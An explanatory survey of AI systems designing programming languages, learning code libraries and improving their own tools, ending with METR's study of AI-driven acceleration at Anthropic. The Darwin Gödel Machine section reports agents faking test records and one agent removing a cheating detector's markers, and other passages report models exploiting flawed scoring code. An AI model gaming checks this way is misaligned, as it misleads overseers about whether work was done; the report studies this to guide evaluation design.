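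*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) provides more direct evidence. As its library grew from zero to 136 skills learned on other robot tasks, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 82.2%. The average success rate of its candidate programs also rose, from 44.1% to 69.1%, so the gain did not come only from picking the best of several attempts. But a stored skill is less useful to a model that can already do the task. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a skill from a different task raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 30% to 44%, while Opus 5's fell from 60% to 56%.

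Coding agents now often have libraries of skills too, usually written instructions that may come with code. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), an earlier test, SkillsBench, found that carefully prepared skills raised average scores by 16.6 percentage points, although results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. *SoK* (2026) reports that skills models wrote for themselves lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points. Earlier systems had succeeded with such skills, including an agent that learned them in the game Minecraft, and *SoK* attributes the difference to automatic checking. The Minecraft agent ran each skill in the game before storing it.

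*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system that scored 85.2% with skills it wrote itself, compared with 81.2% with human-written skills and 74.9% without skills. This comparison covers only the tasks for which the system produced a skill. Agents can also fail to read good libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents never opened an existing production library in 24% of trials, although the prompt had asked them to use it.

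Language models can therefore build libraries worth reusing, most clearly when tasks repeat and a machine can test each addition. Both conditions held when Opus wrote Python functions to generate Brainfuck.

### A language as a search space

Kong, Xu and Fu (2026), in *Improving Auto-Design of Neural PDE Solvers with a Domain-Specific Language*, gave an agent a language designed by people. Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe how quantities such as heat vary across space and time. A neural PDE solver is a neural network trained to approximate the solution to such an equation, and its accuracy depends on many choices about the network and its training. An agent can search for good choices by rewriting Python code, but many of its attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to the equation.

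In the new language, ADSL-PDE, the agent edits only the choices. A program for the temperature of a metal bar might look like this in simplified notation:

```
task:     heat in a bar, both ends kept at 0 degrees
network:  4 layers, 64 units each
physics:  weight of equation 1, weight of ends 10
sampler:  more points where the error is large
trainer:  5000 steps, learning rate 0.001
```

A verifier checks that the parts fit together and rejects, for example, a sampler that the equation's domain does not support. A compiler then turns the program into a working solver. The framework trains each solver briefly, continues training the promising ones and reports the results to the agent, which edits the program again.

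Kong and colleagues designed the syntax, the checks and the compiler, and the agent mainly wrote the programs. From time to time, the agent could also combine parts of successful solvers into a new type, which the framework added to the compiler's code library after validation. The agent could not change the language's rules.

They compared four ways of representing a solver, with the same search budget:

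| Representation | Valid candidates | Average error on four equations |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 34% | 0.00427 |
| Plain configuration file | 62% | 0.00163 |
| Lower-level domain-specific language | 78% | 0.00072 |
| ADSL-PDE | 91% | 0.00011 |

The averages are geometric means. The error fell by a factor of about 40 overall, but the factor ranged from 8 to more than 300 depending on the equation.

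The notation explains only part of the gain. In a separate test, 14 of 30 Python candidates were valid, compared with 13 in a structured format without checks and 23 when validation was added. The ready-made solver code behind the language also helped. Improvement per 100,000 tokens was 12.1% with Python alone, 21.6% with this code and 30.2% with the full system, so the code by itself accounted for about half of the gain.

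Kong and colleagues also report that their solvers beat hand-designed ones on every listed problem, but in their results an established method does better on one of them, a simple advection equation. Their system also had an advantage over fixed designs because they searched for a good design for each problem.

### What a library lacks

Ellis and colleagues describe DreamCoder as creating programming languages. Its libraries supply a vocabulary for a subject, but a full language also defines several things that the libraries do not.

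| | DreamCoder's library | ADSL-PDE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Every function expands into the starting language, whose rules stay the same | The compiler gives each block its meaning |
| Errors | Arise in the underlying operations | The verifier links each error to a line the agent can edit |
| Tools | Those of the starting language | Its own parser, verifier and compiler |
| Excluded programs | None, because the old operations remain available | Programs that define arbitrary functions, import other code or alter the training procedure |

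The starting language's semantics can limit which functions a system may safely extract. Most languages evaluate a function's arguments before its body. In *ReLay*'s chip code, a drawing command moved into an argument would therefore run too early and change the drawing order, so the system rules out functions that would require this move.

The largest difference between a library and a language is that a language can reject programs. If the shop's programmers add `french_total` to a Python library, the next program can still add euros to pounds or change the stored orders. Preventing that takes a rule that rejects programs that do these things, such as a separate type for each currency or an effect declaration.

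A system that only compresses code is not rewarded for inventing an effect declaration like Ronacher's `needs { time }`. The declaration adds nodes to every function that uses the clock and removes none, so it worsens the compression score. A system would have to count the errors the declaration prevents or the failed attempts it avoids to discover its value.

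## Whether AI systems could design better languages than people

People have to decide what an effect declaration should improve before they can reward a system for inventing one. They could disagree about whether it makes a language better, depending on whether they count tokens or missed faults.

### Better for whom

Python and Rust are both successful languages, and their order changes with the criterion:

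| Criterion | One way to measure it | Better language | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Time a beginner needs for a correct program | Python | Rust's rules about memory take time to learn |
| Human reviewers | Share of planted faults that a reader finds | Unclear | Python is shorter, but Rust programmers must write out the types of a function's inputs and results |
| Machine writers | Output tokens per task | Python | Most models use more tokens in Rust |
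| Speed | Running time | Rust | Its compiler produces machine code in advance |
| Safety | Share of faulty programs that fail to compile or start | Rust | The compiler checks types and most uses of memory |
| Long-term maintenance | Work per change after several years | Unclear | Rust's compiler finds code that a change has broken, but Python code is often quicker to rewrite |

The entry for machine writers comes from the comparison by Wu and colleagues, and the entry for speed is uncontroversial. Most of the other entries reflect programmers' common experience more than controlled measurement.

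Turning these rows into one ranking requires deciding how much each criterion matters, which depends on the job. Suppose an agent can write the shop's nightly report for $10 in Python or $13 in Rust, and each run then costs 5 cents in Python or 1 cent in Rust. Python is cheaper overall if the owner drops the report after two months, but Rust is cheaper if the report runs for more than 75 nights.

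A new language would be better for every purpose only if it did at least as well as the old one on every criterion and better on at least one. Designing a language that is better for one kind of user and one kind of task is far easier.

### What studies of programmers have found

Language designers have mostly relied on experience and taste, and researchers have had limited success in checking those choices afterwards. The best-known attempt is *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* by Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014). They collected 729 projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits, and identified bug fixes by searching the commit messages for words such as "bug" and "error". They estimated how the number of fixes varied by language, controlling for factors such as a project's age and size.

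Eleven languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. Functional languages, in which programmers build programs mainly from functions and avoid changing stored data, did somewhat better than procedural ones, and languages with strict type systems did somewhat better than those with lax ones. But even in this analysis, the choice of language accounted for less than 1% of the variation in bug fixes.

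Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) repeated the work in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* and found serious faults in the data. Some files that Ray and colleagues had counted as TypeScript were translations of a program's menus and messages, which used the same file extension. The team also checked a sample of the supposed bug fixes by hand and found that about a third did not fix a bug.

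The original analysis also did not correct for testing many languages at once. Even if language makes no difference, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 58% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁷) of producing at least one false alarm. After Berger and colleagues cleaned the data and corrected the statistics, only four languages still had a significant association with bug fixes, and the effects were tiny. The original team disputed the criticism in a published rebuttal.

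Cleaner data would not settle the question, because teams choose their languages. A team that picks Haskell probably differs from one that picks PHP in its training and the software it writes. A high count of bug fixes can also mean a team looks hard for bugs.

Controlled trials avoid this problem by assigning people to languages. In *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, Stefik and Siebert (2013) had beginners write short programs in six languages. One was Randomo, a placebo language for which the researchers picked some keywords at random from the standard character set. Beginners were not significantly more accurate in Perl or Java than in Randomo, but they were in Python, Ruby and Quorum. Stefik had a stake in Quorum, which he helped create, but that can't explain the good results for Python and Ruby. The trial measured how easily beginners pick up a notation,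 which may matter little to someone who has used it for ten years.

Trials of static typing, in which a compiler checks types before the program runs, gave mixed results. In *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems*, Hanenberg (2010) had 49 people spend 27 hours building a parser in a language he had designed for the experiment. Development time did not clearly differ between the versions of the language with and without static types. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2014) found that static types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors, but did not help them fix errors in a program's logic. The compiler in the earlier bug fix had the same limits.

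These trials each tested one feature for a few hours or days. They are useful evidence about beginners' syntax and about types, but most language design decisions have never been tested in a trial. Because nobody has measured the merits of existing languages very well, it would be hard to show that an AI had designed a better one.

### Building and testing candidate languages

The case for AI designers starts with the number of designs they could try. Human designers get perhaps a few serious attempts in a career. If agents can build a candidate language with little effort, other agents can write thousands of programs in it, and a search can keep the designs that work best, alter them and test them again.

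There is good evidence that candidate languages are cheap to produce. Carlini spent about $20,000 on a full C compiler, and a small experimental language costs much less. Ronacher says a new language now needs fewer libraries of its own, because an agent can port one when needed. He had an agent rebuild an Ethernet driver in JavaScript from existing versions in other languages, which was easier than connecting his program to one of those versions.

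In one of the special experiments in the chess study, Codex designed GAMBIT, a language for chess engines, and wrote a transpiler to translate it into C++. It then wrote an engine in GAMBIT. Acher and Jézéquel left this engine out of their main comparison because Codex had followed a different procedure from the one used for the other engines.

GAMBIT shows that an agent can take a language from an idea to a program that uses it. It provides almost no evidence about whether the language is good, because there was only one design and the agent that designed it was also its user. The study also set no common budget, so its ordinary C++ engines are not a matched comparison. A high rating for the GAMBIT engine could come from its search method or the underlying C++ compiler rather than from the language.

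A quickly built candidate language may do badly for reasons unrelated to its design. Ronacher finds that agents struggle with Swift, although models' training data contains plenty of it, because the tools for building Apple applications are hard to use. Agents do passably in Zig, which is rarer and changes often, once he points them to the right documentation. A search that compared prototypes could easily reject a good language because its prototype had a bad compiler.

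The strongest part of the case concerns testing. "No human wants to be subject to surveys, but agents don't care," Ronacher writes, and he hopes that measurement will replace some of the opinion in language design. The difference in scale is large. Suppose agents solve 60% of their tasks in one version of a language, and the designer wants to know whether a change raises this to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% level, each version needs about

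(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

runs. At an assumed $2 per run, testing both versions would cost about $5,900. The same test with programmers, at four hours each and $150 an hour, would cost about $1.8 million, and someone would have to find 2,940 of them.

The formula applies to independent runs, but Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. The designer would therefore need many different tasks, not just repeated runs of a few. Preparing the test would cost more, but agents would still be far cheaper than people.

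A larger problem is that agents do better with constructs they already know. A new kind of loop might raise success by 4 percentage points by preventing a common mistake, but lower it by 10 because it is unfamiliar. It would score 6 points worse in its first test, and the search would discard it. Ronacher expects successful new languages to keep familiar syntax. That makes sense for a language that agents will use soon, but it would keep a search close to existing languages.

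A designer could remove part of the handicap by training small models from scratch on equal amounts of code translated into each candidate language, although small models may not have the same difficulties as large ones.

Agents' weaknesses also change quickly. In February 2026, Ronacher observed that agents often lost count of closing parentheses, had trouble editing code whose meaning depends on indentation, and tended to catch every error and then recover badly. He expected future models to overcome at least some of these problems. Programming languages can last for decades, as FORTRAN has for nearly seventy years, so a language designed around the weaknesses of one generation of models could remain in use long after those weaknesses are gone.

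Tests on agents also measure only one kind of user directly. If a language lets agents finish quickly but makes their code hard to check, the agents' success rate will not show it. Ronacher thinks that understanding code matters more as agents write more of it, and that even a user who can't program should be able to find out what a program will do. Checking whether a language makes that possible requires tests with people, at the usual cost of human studies.

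### What a search might select

When a search compares many candidates, some will do well by luck. Suppose 100 candidate languages all have a true success rate of 60%, and each gets 100 runs. The standard error of each score is 4.9 percentage points, and the best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will appear to have a success rate of about 72%, though it is no better than the others. If it is tested again on new tasks, its score should fall back to about 60%.

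METR found a similar effect in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to improve on an already fast record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

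More runs do not help when the score rewards the wrong thing. If a designer scores languages by how often a program compiles at the first attempt, the easiest way to raise the score is to remove checks. A language that silently treats the text "900" as a number and skips any order it cannot read would score very well. The shop's owner would get a total every time but could not tell when it was wrong.

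A search could also build answers to the test tasks into the language. If many tasks ask for sales totals by country, a command called `french_total` would shorten the solutions and look like progress. Hidden tasks make this harder, and so does a penalty for the size of the language, as in library learning. Some tricks take closer supervision to catch. After cases like the CSS chess engine that relied on a Python library, Acher and Jézéquel recommend reading each engine's code, searching it for borrowed libraries and checking that the engine's test does not depend on the engine itself.

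Some faults in a language's design take years to appear. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, introduced the null reference in the language ALGOL W in 1965. It allows a variable that should refer to an order, for example, to refer to nothing, and a program can crash when it tries to read that order's amount. Hoare later called it his "billion-dollar mistake". He had added it because it was easy to implement, and short test programs would have given him little reason to remove it.

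Python's handling of text took many years to repair. The language first appeared in February 1991, eight months before the first version of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts. Python 2 let programmers mix text with raw bytes, which worked for plain English but often failed for other languages. Python 3 separated the two in 2008, but the change broke so much existing code that official support for Python 2 continued until 2020.

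Agents could shorten the wait by simulating maintenance. One agent would write the shop's software, and others with fresh contexts would then make a hundred successive changes, such as adding a currency or a new kind of return. Counting the files changed and the faults introduced would show whether small changes spread through the code. Such a test could well have exposed the problems with null references within days. But someone has to write the list of changes, and a list from early 1991 would probably not have included support for an international character standard that did not yet exist.

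### Whether a new abstraction can be tested

Lattner doubts that search can produce the most valuable kind of improvement. He argues that progress in compilers came from conceptual leaps, such as new intermediate representations, while coding agents do well when success is already measurable. He says a new abstraction lacks such a measure because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." He thinks that language models generate solutions near the centre of what people have already written, and that this explains the familiar design of the Claude C Compiler.

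But human designers also take most of their material from earlier work, as Lattner did in his compilers. The Rust project's reference manual lists Haskell as the source of the idea behind Rust's traits, which describe what different types can do, the ML family of languages as the source of pattern matching, and the experimental language Cyclone as the source of part of Rust's approach to memory. If recombining old ideas can produce Rust, a designer that only recombines them is not obviously at a disadvantage.

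Rust's designers added a goal and a long process of selection. Their goal was to rule out most memory errors without a garbage collector, the software that finds and frees unused memory while a program runs. As part of the selection, they removed features they had already built, including a system of lightweight threads, before the first stable release in 2015.

Once the goal was clear, much of the idea could be tested by counting how many programs with known memory errors the compiler accepts and how many correct programs it rejects. Lattner's objection is therefore strongest when it is applied to choosing which problem a language should solve. An AI system that is given the problem and a way to score solutions has a much easier job than one that must first notice the problem.

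### Evidence from other design work

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents go beyond human designs in machine learning. The agents had to invent methods for six tasks, including recognising bird species, classifying emotions in text and forecasting weather data. The team tested six agents on each task, with and without a folder of research papers and code, which gave 72 configurations. Each agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten methods, receiving only a score after each submission.

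To compare designs, the team collected 327 entries by human researchers. For each task, they divided the methods into modules and listed the known choices for each module. In a forecasting method, one module might rescale the data and another might combine several predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ, so a copy of a published method with one part replaced is at distance 1 from the original.

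Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, eight of them on emotion classification. In predicting missing links in a network, the best agent scored 15% below the best human method, and on one of the forecasting tasks its error was 35% higher.

| Distance from the nearest human method | Share of agents' methods |
|---|---|
| 0 (same choice in every module) | 45.3% |
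| 1 | 28.4% |
| 2 or more, or outside the list of modules | 26.3% |

Only 23 of the methods (3.2%) did not fit the modules the team had derived from human work, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task. All ten record-matching configurations did best with an ensemble, a familiar technique that combines the predictions of several models.

The main finding, that 96.8% of the methods stayed within human design spaces, slightly understates how inventive the agents were, because when an agent made an unprecedented choice for a familiar module, the team added that choice to the list and counted the method as inside the space. New choices made up 4.7% of the total. The main figures also have no human baseline. Most published methods probably resemble earlier ones too, and a distance of 1 or 2 may be typical of a good human paper.

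One result suggests that the harness matters as much as the model. Codex and MLEvolve, a framework built to search for new algorithms, both used GPT-5.5. At least 68% of Codex's methods were within a distance of 1 from a human method, compared with 16.4% of MLEvolve's. But MLEvolve also had the worst average rank of all the agents. Its developers had made the model explore, but most of the methods it found were poor. Methods that differ more from human ones can still perform better. The agents' best weather forecaster differed from its nearest human counterpart in three modules and had a 4.6% lower error than the best human method.

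The agents searched online for existing methods in only 2 of 60 configurations, and agents with a folder of papers opened only 5.4% of its contents. Their work therefore resembled human work mostly because of what they had learned in training. An agent that does not know the literature well can also mistake an old idea for a new one.

Machine learning tasks provide a score, but other tasks need experts to judge the result. Kinniment and colleagues at METR included two such tasks in their November 2026 tests of publicly available models. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

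Designing an evaluation is probably the closest of these tasks to designing a language. Both require the designer to decide what matters, foresee how others will use or misuse the result, and keep it simple enough to work with. But the news reports are second-hand, and the strength of the finding depends on how many evaluations the staff judged and how strict they were. If they had judged 20, finding none useful would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. METR's staff also design evaluations for a living, so they may have set a high standard for "useful".

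The models did better in the speedrun, which is scored by time. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas could go into the project, though many were not very original, and praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 in particular.

This contrast fits a common view of where agents are strong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written that they do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need little novel thinking. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such patterns in METR's task data and found little or no support for them. It attributes this result more to the limitations of the analysis and the small range of the data than to a flaw in the idea, so the view remains plausible but has little statistical support.

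Poor judgment would matter less if someone could cheaply sort good designs from bad ones. Suppose one proposed language in 200 is worth having, and an expert needs two hours at $150 an hour to assess each. Finding a good one would cost $60,000 in expert time. If automatic tests first removed enough bad designs that one in ten of the rest was good, it would cost $3,000. Models that judged designs as well as experts could reduce the cost further, but current models' results on philosophical arguments are a reason to doubt that they can judge that well yet.

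AI systems are most likely to succeed first at designing small languages meant for machines to write, in fields where software can score the finished programs. The evidence is much weaker for general-purpose languages, whose code people have to review and maintain for decades, because the useful measurements take a long time and depend on people.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would begin with a written brief, such as one for a language for small shops' sales reports, and agreed weights for the criteria. Several human teams and several AI systems would design languages to meet the brief, with the same budget. Agents would build all the compilers from the finished designs, so a human team with better compiler engineers would have no advantage.

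Outsiders would write the test tasks after the designs were final. Agents that had taken no part in the design would write programs in each language, and programmers would be assigned a language at random. Reviewers would look for planted faults, and a long series of changes would test maintenance. Each language would also need a version with scrambled keywords, like Randomo, to show how much of its score came from familiar words. Python would be the baseline, because both new languages could be worse than an existing one.

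The number of languages matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the languages within each group vary in quality with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With *k* languages per group and unlimited runs, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

8 · √(2/*k*)

With ten languages in each group, this is 3.6 points, and the study would reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. With one language in each group, even a million runs would show very little about whether AI systems or people design better languages, though they could establish which of those two languages was better.

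Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language designed by an AI system with one designed by people for the same task. In the GAMBIT experiment, an agent designed a language, but no human team designed one to compare it with. Kong and colleagues compared their language for equation solvers with Python, but people had designed both.

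## How AI systems improve their own tools

Coding agents depend on harnesses, compilers and other tools that are themselves programs, so an agent can try to improve them. If better tools make the next improvement easier, the gains can compound. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026) found that some use it whenever a model's abilities help develop better models, while others require growth that keeps accelerating or that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term in its full sense for systems that can build their own successors.

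### Four things to improve

How success is measured and how long a result takes depend heavily on what the agent is improving. The delays given here are rough estimates.

| Target | Measure of success | Delay before a result | Who usually approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Share of test tasks solved, and cost per task | Hours to days | The harness's developers |
| Compilers and numerical kernels | Running time, with correct results | Minutes for one routine, months of use for a whole compiler | Engineers who maintain the code |
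| Training code | Computing cost of reaching a given level of ability | Hours for a small trial, weeks or months for a full-sized model | Researchers who control the computing budget |
| Programming language | Faults prevented and work saved over years of changes | Years | The designers, then every team that considers adopting it |

A numerical kernel is a short, heavily used routine, such as one that multiplies large tables of numbers on a graphics processor. It is unrelated to an operating system kernel such as Linux.

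Quick automated tests do not replace maintainers' approval. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

### Searching for faster code with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind that improves programs by trial and selection. It works much like genetic programming, but language models propose the changes.

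Suppose the shop wants a shorter route for its delivery van. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple program that visits customers in the order they placed their orders, and writes an evaluator that measures the route. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the loop that follows. Applied to the van, it would go like this:

1. The system picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with the instructions.
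2. A language model proposes a change, such as always driving to the nearest remaining customer.
3. The system compiles the new program and runs the evaluator, which reports 84 kilometres instead of 97.
4. If the program is correct and ranks well, the system adds it to the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

If the system kept only the best program, it could get stuck on one idea. To avoid this, it can maintain several separate populations or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

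The evaluator determines what counts as an improvement. If it scores a van-routing program only on distance, a program that never moves the van gets the best score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited imprecise numerical checks instead of solving the mathematical problem. Writing a good evaluator can take far longer than running the search. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

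AlphaEvolve's developers reported that a search typically needs thousands of model outputs. At $5 per million output tokens, 5,000 outputs of 10,000 tokens each would cost $250. Testing each resulting program for five minutes would take about 417 hours of computer time. When programs are slow to test, the testing can easily cost more than the model's output.

*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that much. The developers described such gains as moderate and said that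 feeding them back into AlphaEvolve took months.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system's algorithms were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) had announced limited access for Google Cloud customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. These are Google's own accounts of its product, but its decision to use the algorithms is some evidence that they work outside the evaluator.

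Other researchers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of the nine problems. This second comparison is more reliable because all three systems had the same budget. EvoX, a successor from March 2026, also evolves the search strategy, so the method for choosing and altering programs can improve during the run.

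### An agent that rewrites its own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for better versions of a coding agent. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for a coding agent, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead.

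The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model read the record of a task that the parent had failed and suggested a general improvement. The parent then edited its own harness, and the new version attempted a set of benchmark tasks. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive even when it scored lower than its parent, because a later change might build on it.

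After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's parameters did not change. The gains came from features such as editing particular lines instead of rewriting whole files, and generating several solutions before choosing one. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

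Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes. The best agent it produced scored 39%, 11 points below the full system, which suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. The evidence is fairly weak, because with 200 test tasks the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, before allowing for luck in the search. Picking the highest score from dozens of agents also tends to overstate how good the best one is. Without the archive, when every agent had to build on the latest version, the best score was only 23%.

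The system also produced two clear cases of cheating. Some agents wrote fake records of tests they had never run, then treated the fake results as proof that their code worked. When the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding this, one agent removed the markers that the detector used to find faked results and got a perfect score without solving the problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though, when asked, they could state that users would not want this. An agent that can edit its harness has more opportunities to cheat, so the scoring software needs to run where the agent cannot change it.

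A better harness may matter less for a stronger model. In LoLBench, Opus 5 solved as many tasks in the simple mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets an agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. That could make the gains last longer, but the measure of success still comes from outside the system.

### When gains compound

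Suppose a new harness makes an agent 10% more productive. The agent uses the extra productivity to find another improvement, worth 5%, and that leads to one worth 2.5%. Each gain is half the previous one, so the total approaches 20%.

In general, let the first gain be *g* and let each gain make possible another one *r* times as large. The total is

*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *r*)

for *r* below 1. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. For a first gain of 10%:

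| *r* | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula adds percentages. Multiplying the gains in the example would give about 21%, but the condition for a limit is the same.

When *r* is close to 1, the total depends far more on *r* than on the first gain, *g*. Doubling *g* doubles the total, but so does raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9, and raising *r* to 0.95 doubles it again. A large first gain with little feedback is a one-time gain. If a compiler runs 10% faster but compiling takes only a twentieth of an agent's time, the next improvement arrives about half a per cent sooner.

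The formula also leaves out how long each round takes. The example reaches 17.5% after two rounds, which would take a year at six months per round but only two weeks at one week per round. A harness can go through many rounds while a company trains one large model.

In practice, *r* will not stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% of the greatest possible efficiency. Agents can make it at most twice as fast, however good they become. They also consider training that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, a tenfold improvement in one makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement in that process can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. With such a limit, progress can be fast at first and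 then stall.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but a large first harvest is weak evidence of how much is left for it. A more capable model can reach higher, so later harvests depend on whether each one contributes enough to the next model.

### METR's study of Anthropic

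The best outside evidence on this feedback comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

The blogger thezvi quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously estimated a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

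METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If the rate of progress doubled, this would mean AI added 80% to the old rate. The uncertainty in the total acceleration matters more than the exact share. Even with the share fixed at 80%, AI could have added from 24% to 160% to the old rate, depending on whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

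AI contributed mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This fits OpenAI's data, in which agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered this very weak evidence. The answers came from quick polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and one person's output doesn't measure the company's rate of progress. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

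Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic models, coding agents must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. In one such model, output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With a share of 40%, chosen here for illustration, the result is 8^0.4, or about 2.3. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. The GitHub data make this doubtful, because AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

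METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But the past year's figure could understate the speed of progress in the coming year if AI takes over more of the research.

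Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of this. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, training data and about 15 interviews, but Anthropic denied a small number of its requests. Anthropic also redacted the public version of the report, originally about 100 pages long, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say which conclusions relied on redacted material, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

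Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said METR believed AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

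### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate on its own. If AI doubles a company's research effort once, progress may run twice as fast at first, then slow as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the condition under which acceleration would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

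Their simplest usable version multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of ability) × (gain in ability from better algorithms) > 1

The first quantity is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1%, because efficiency and effort had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The missing quantity is how much one more point on the index increases research effort, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

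For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its total research effort by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points added since February 2025, when coding agents offered no clear benefit, by taking the sixteenth root of 4, which is about 1.09.

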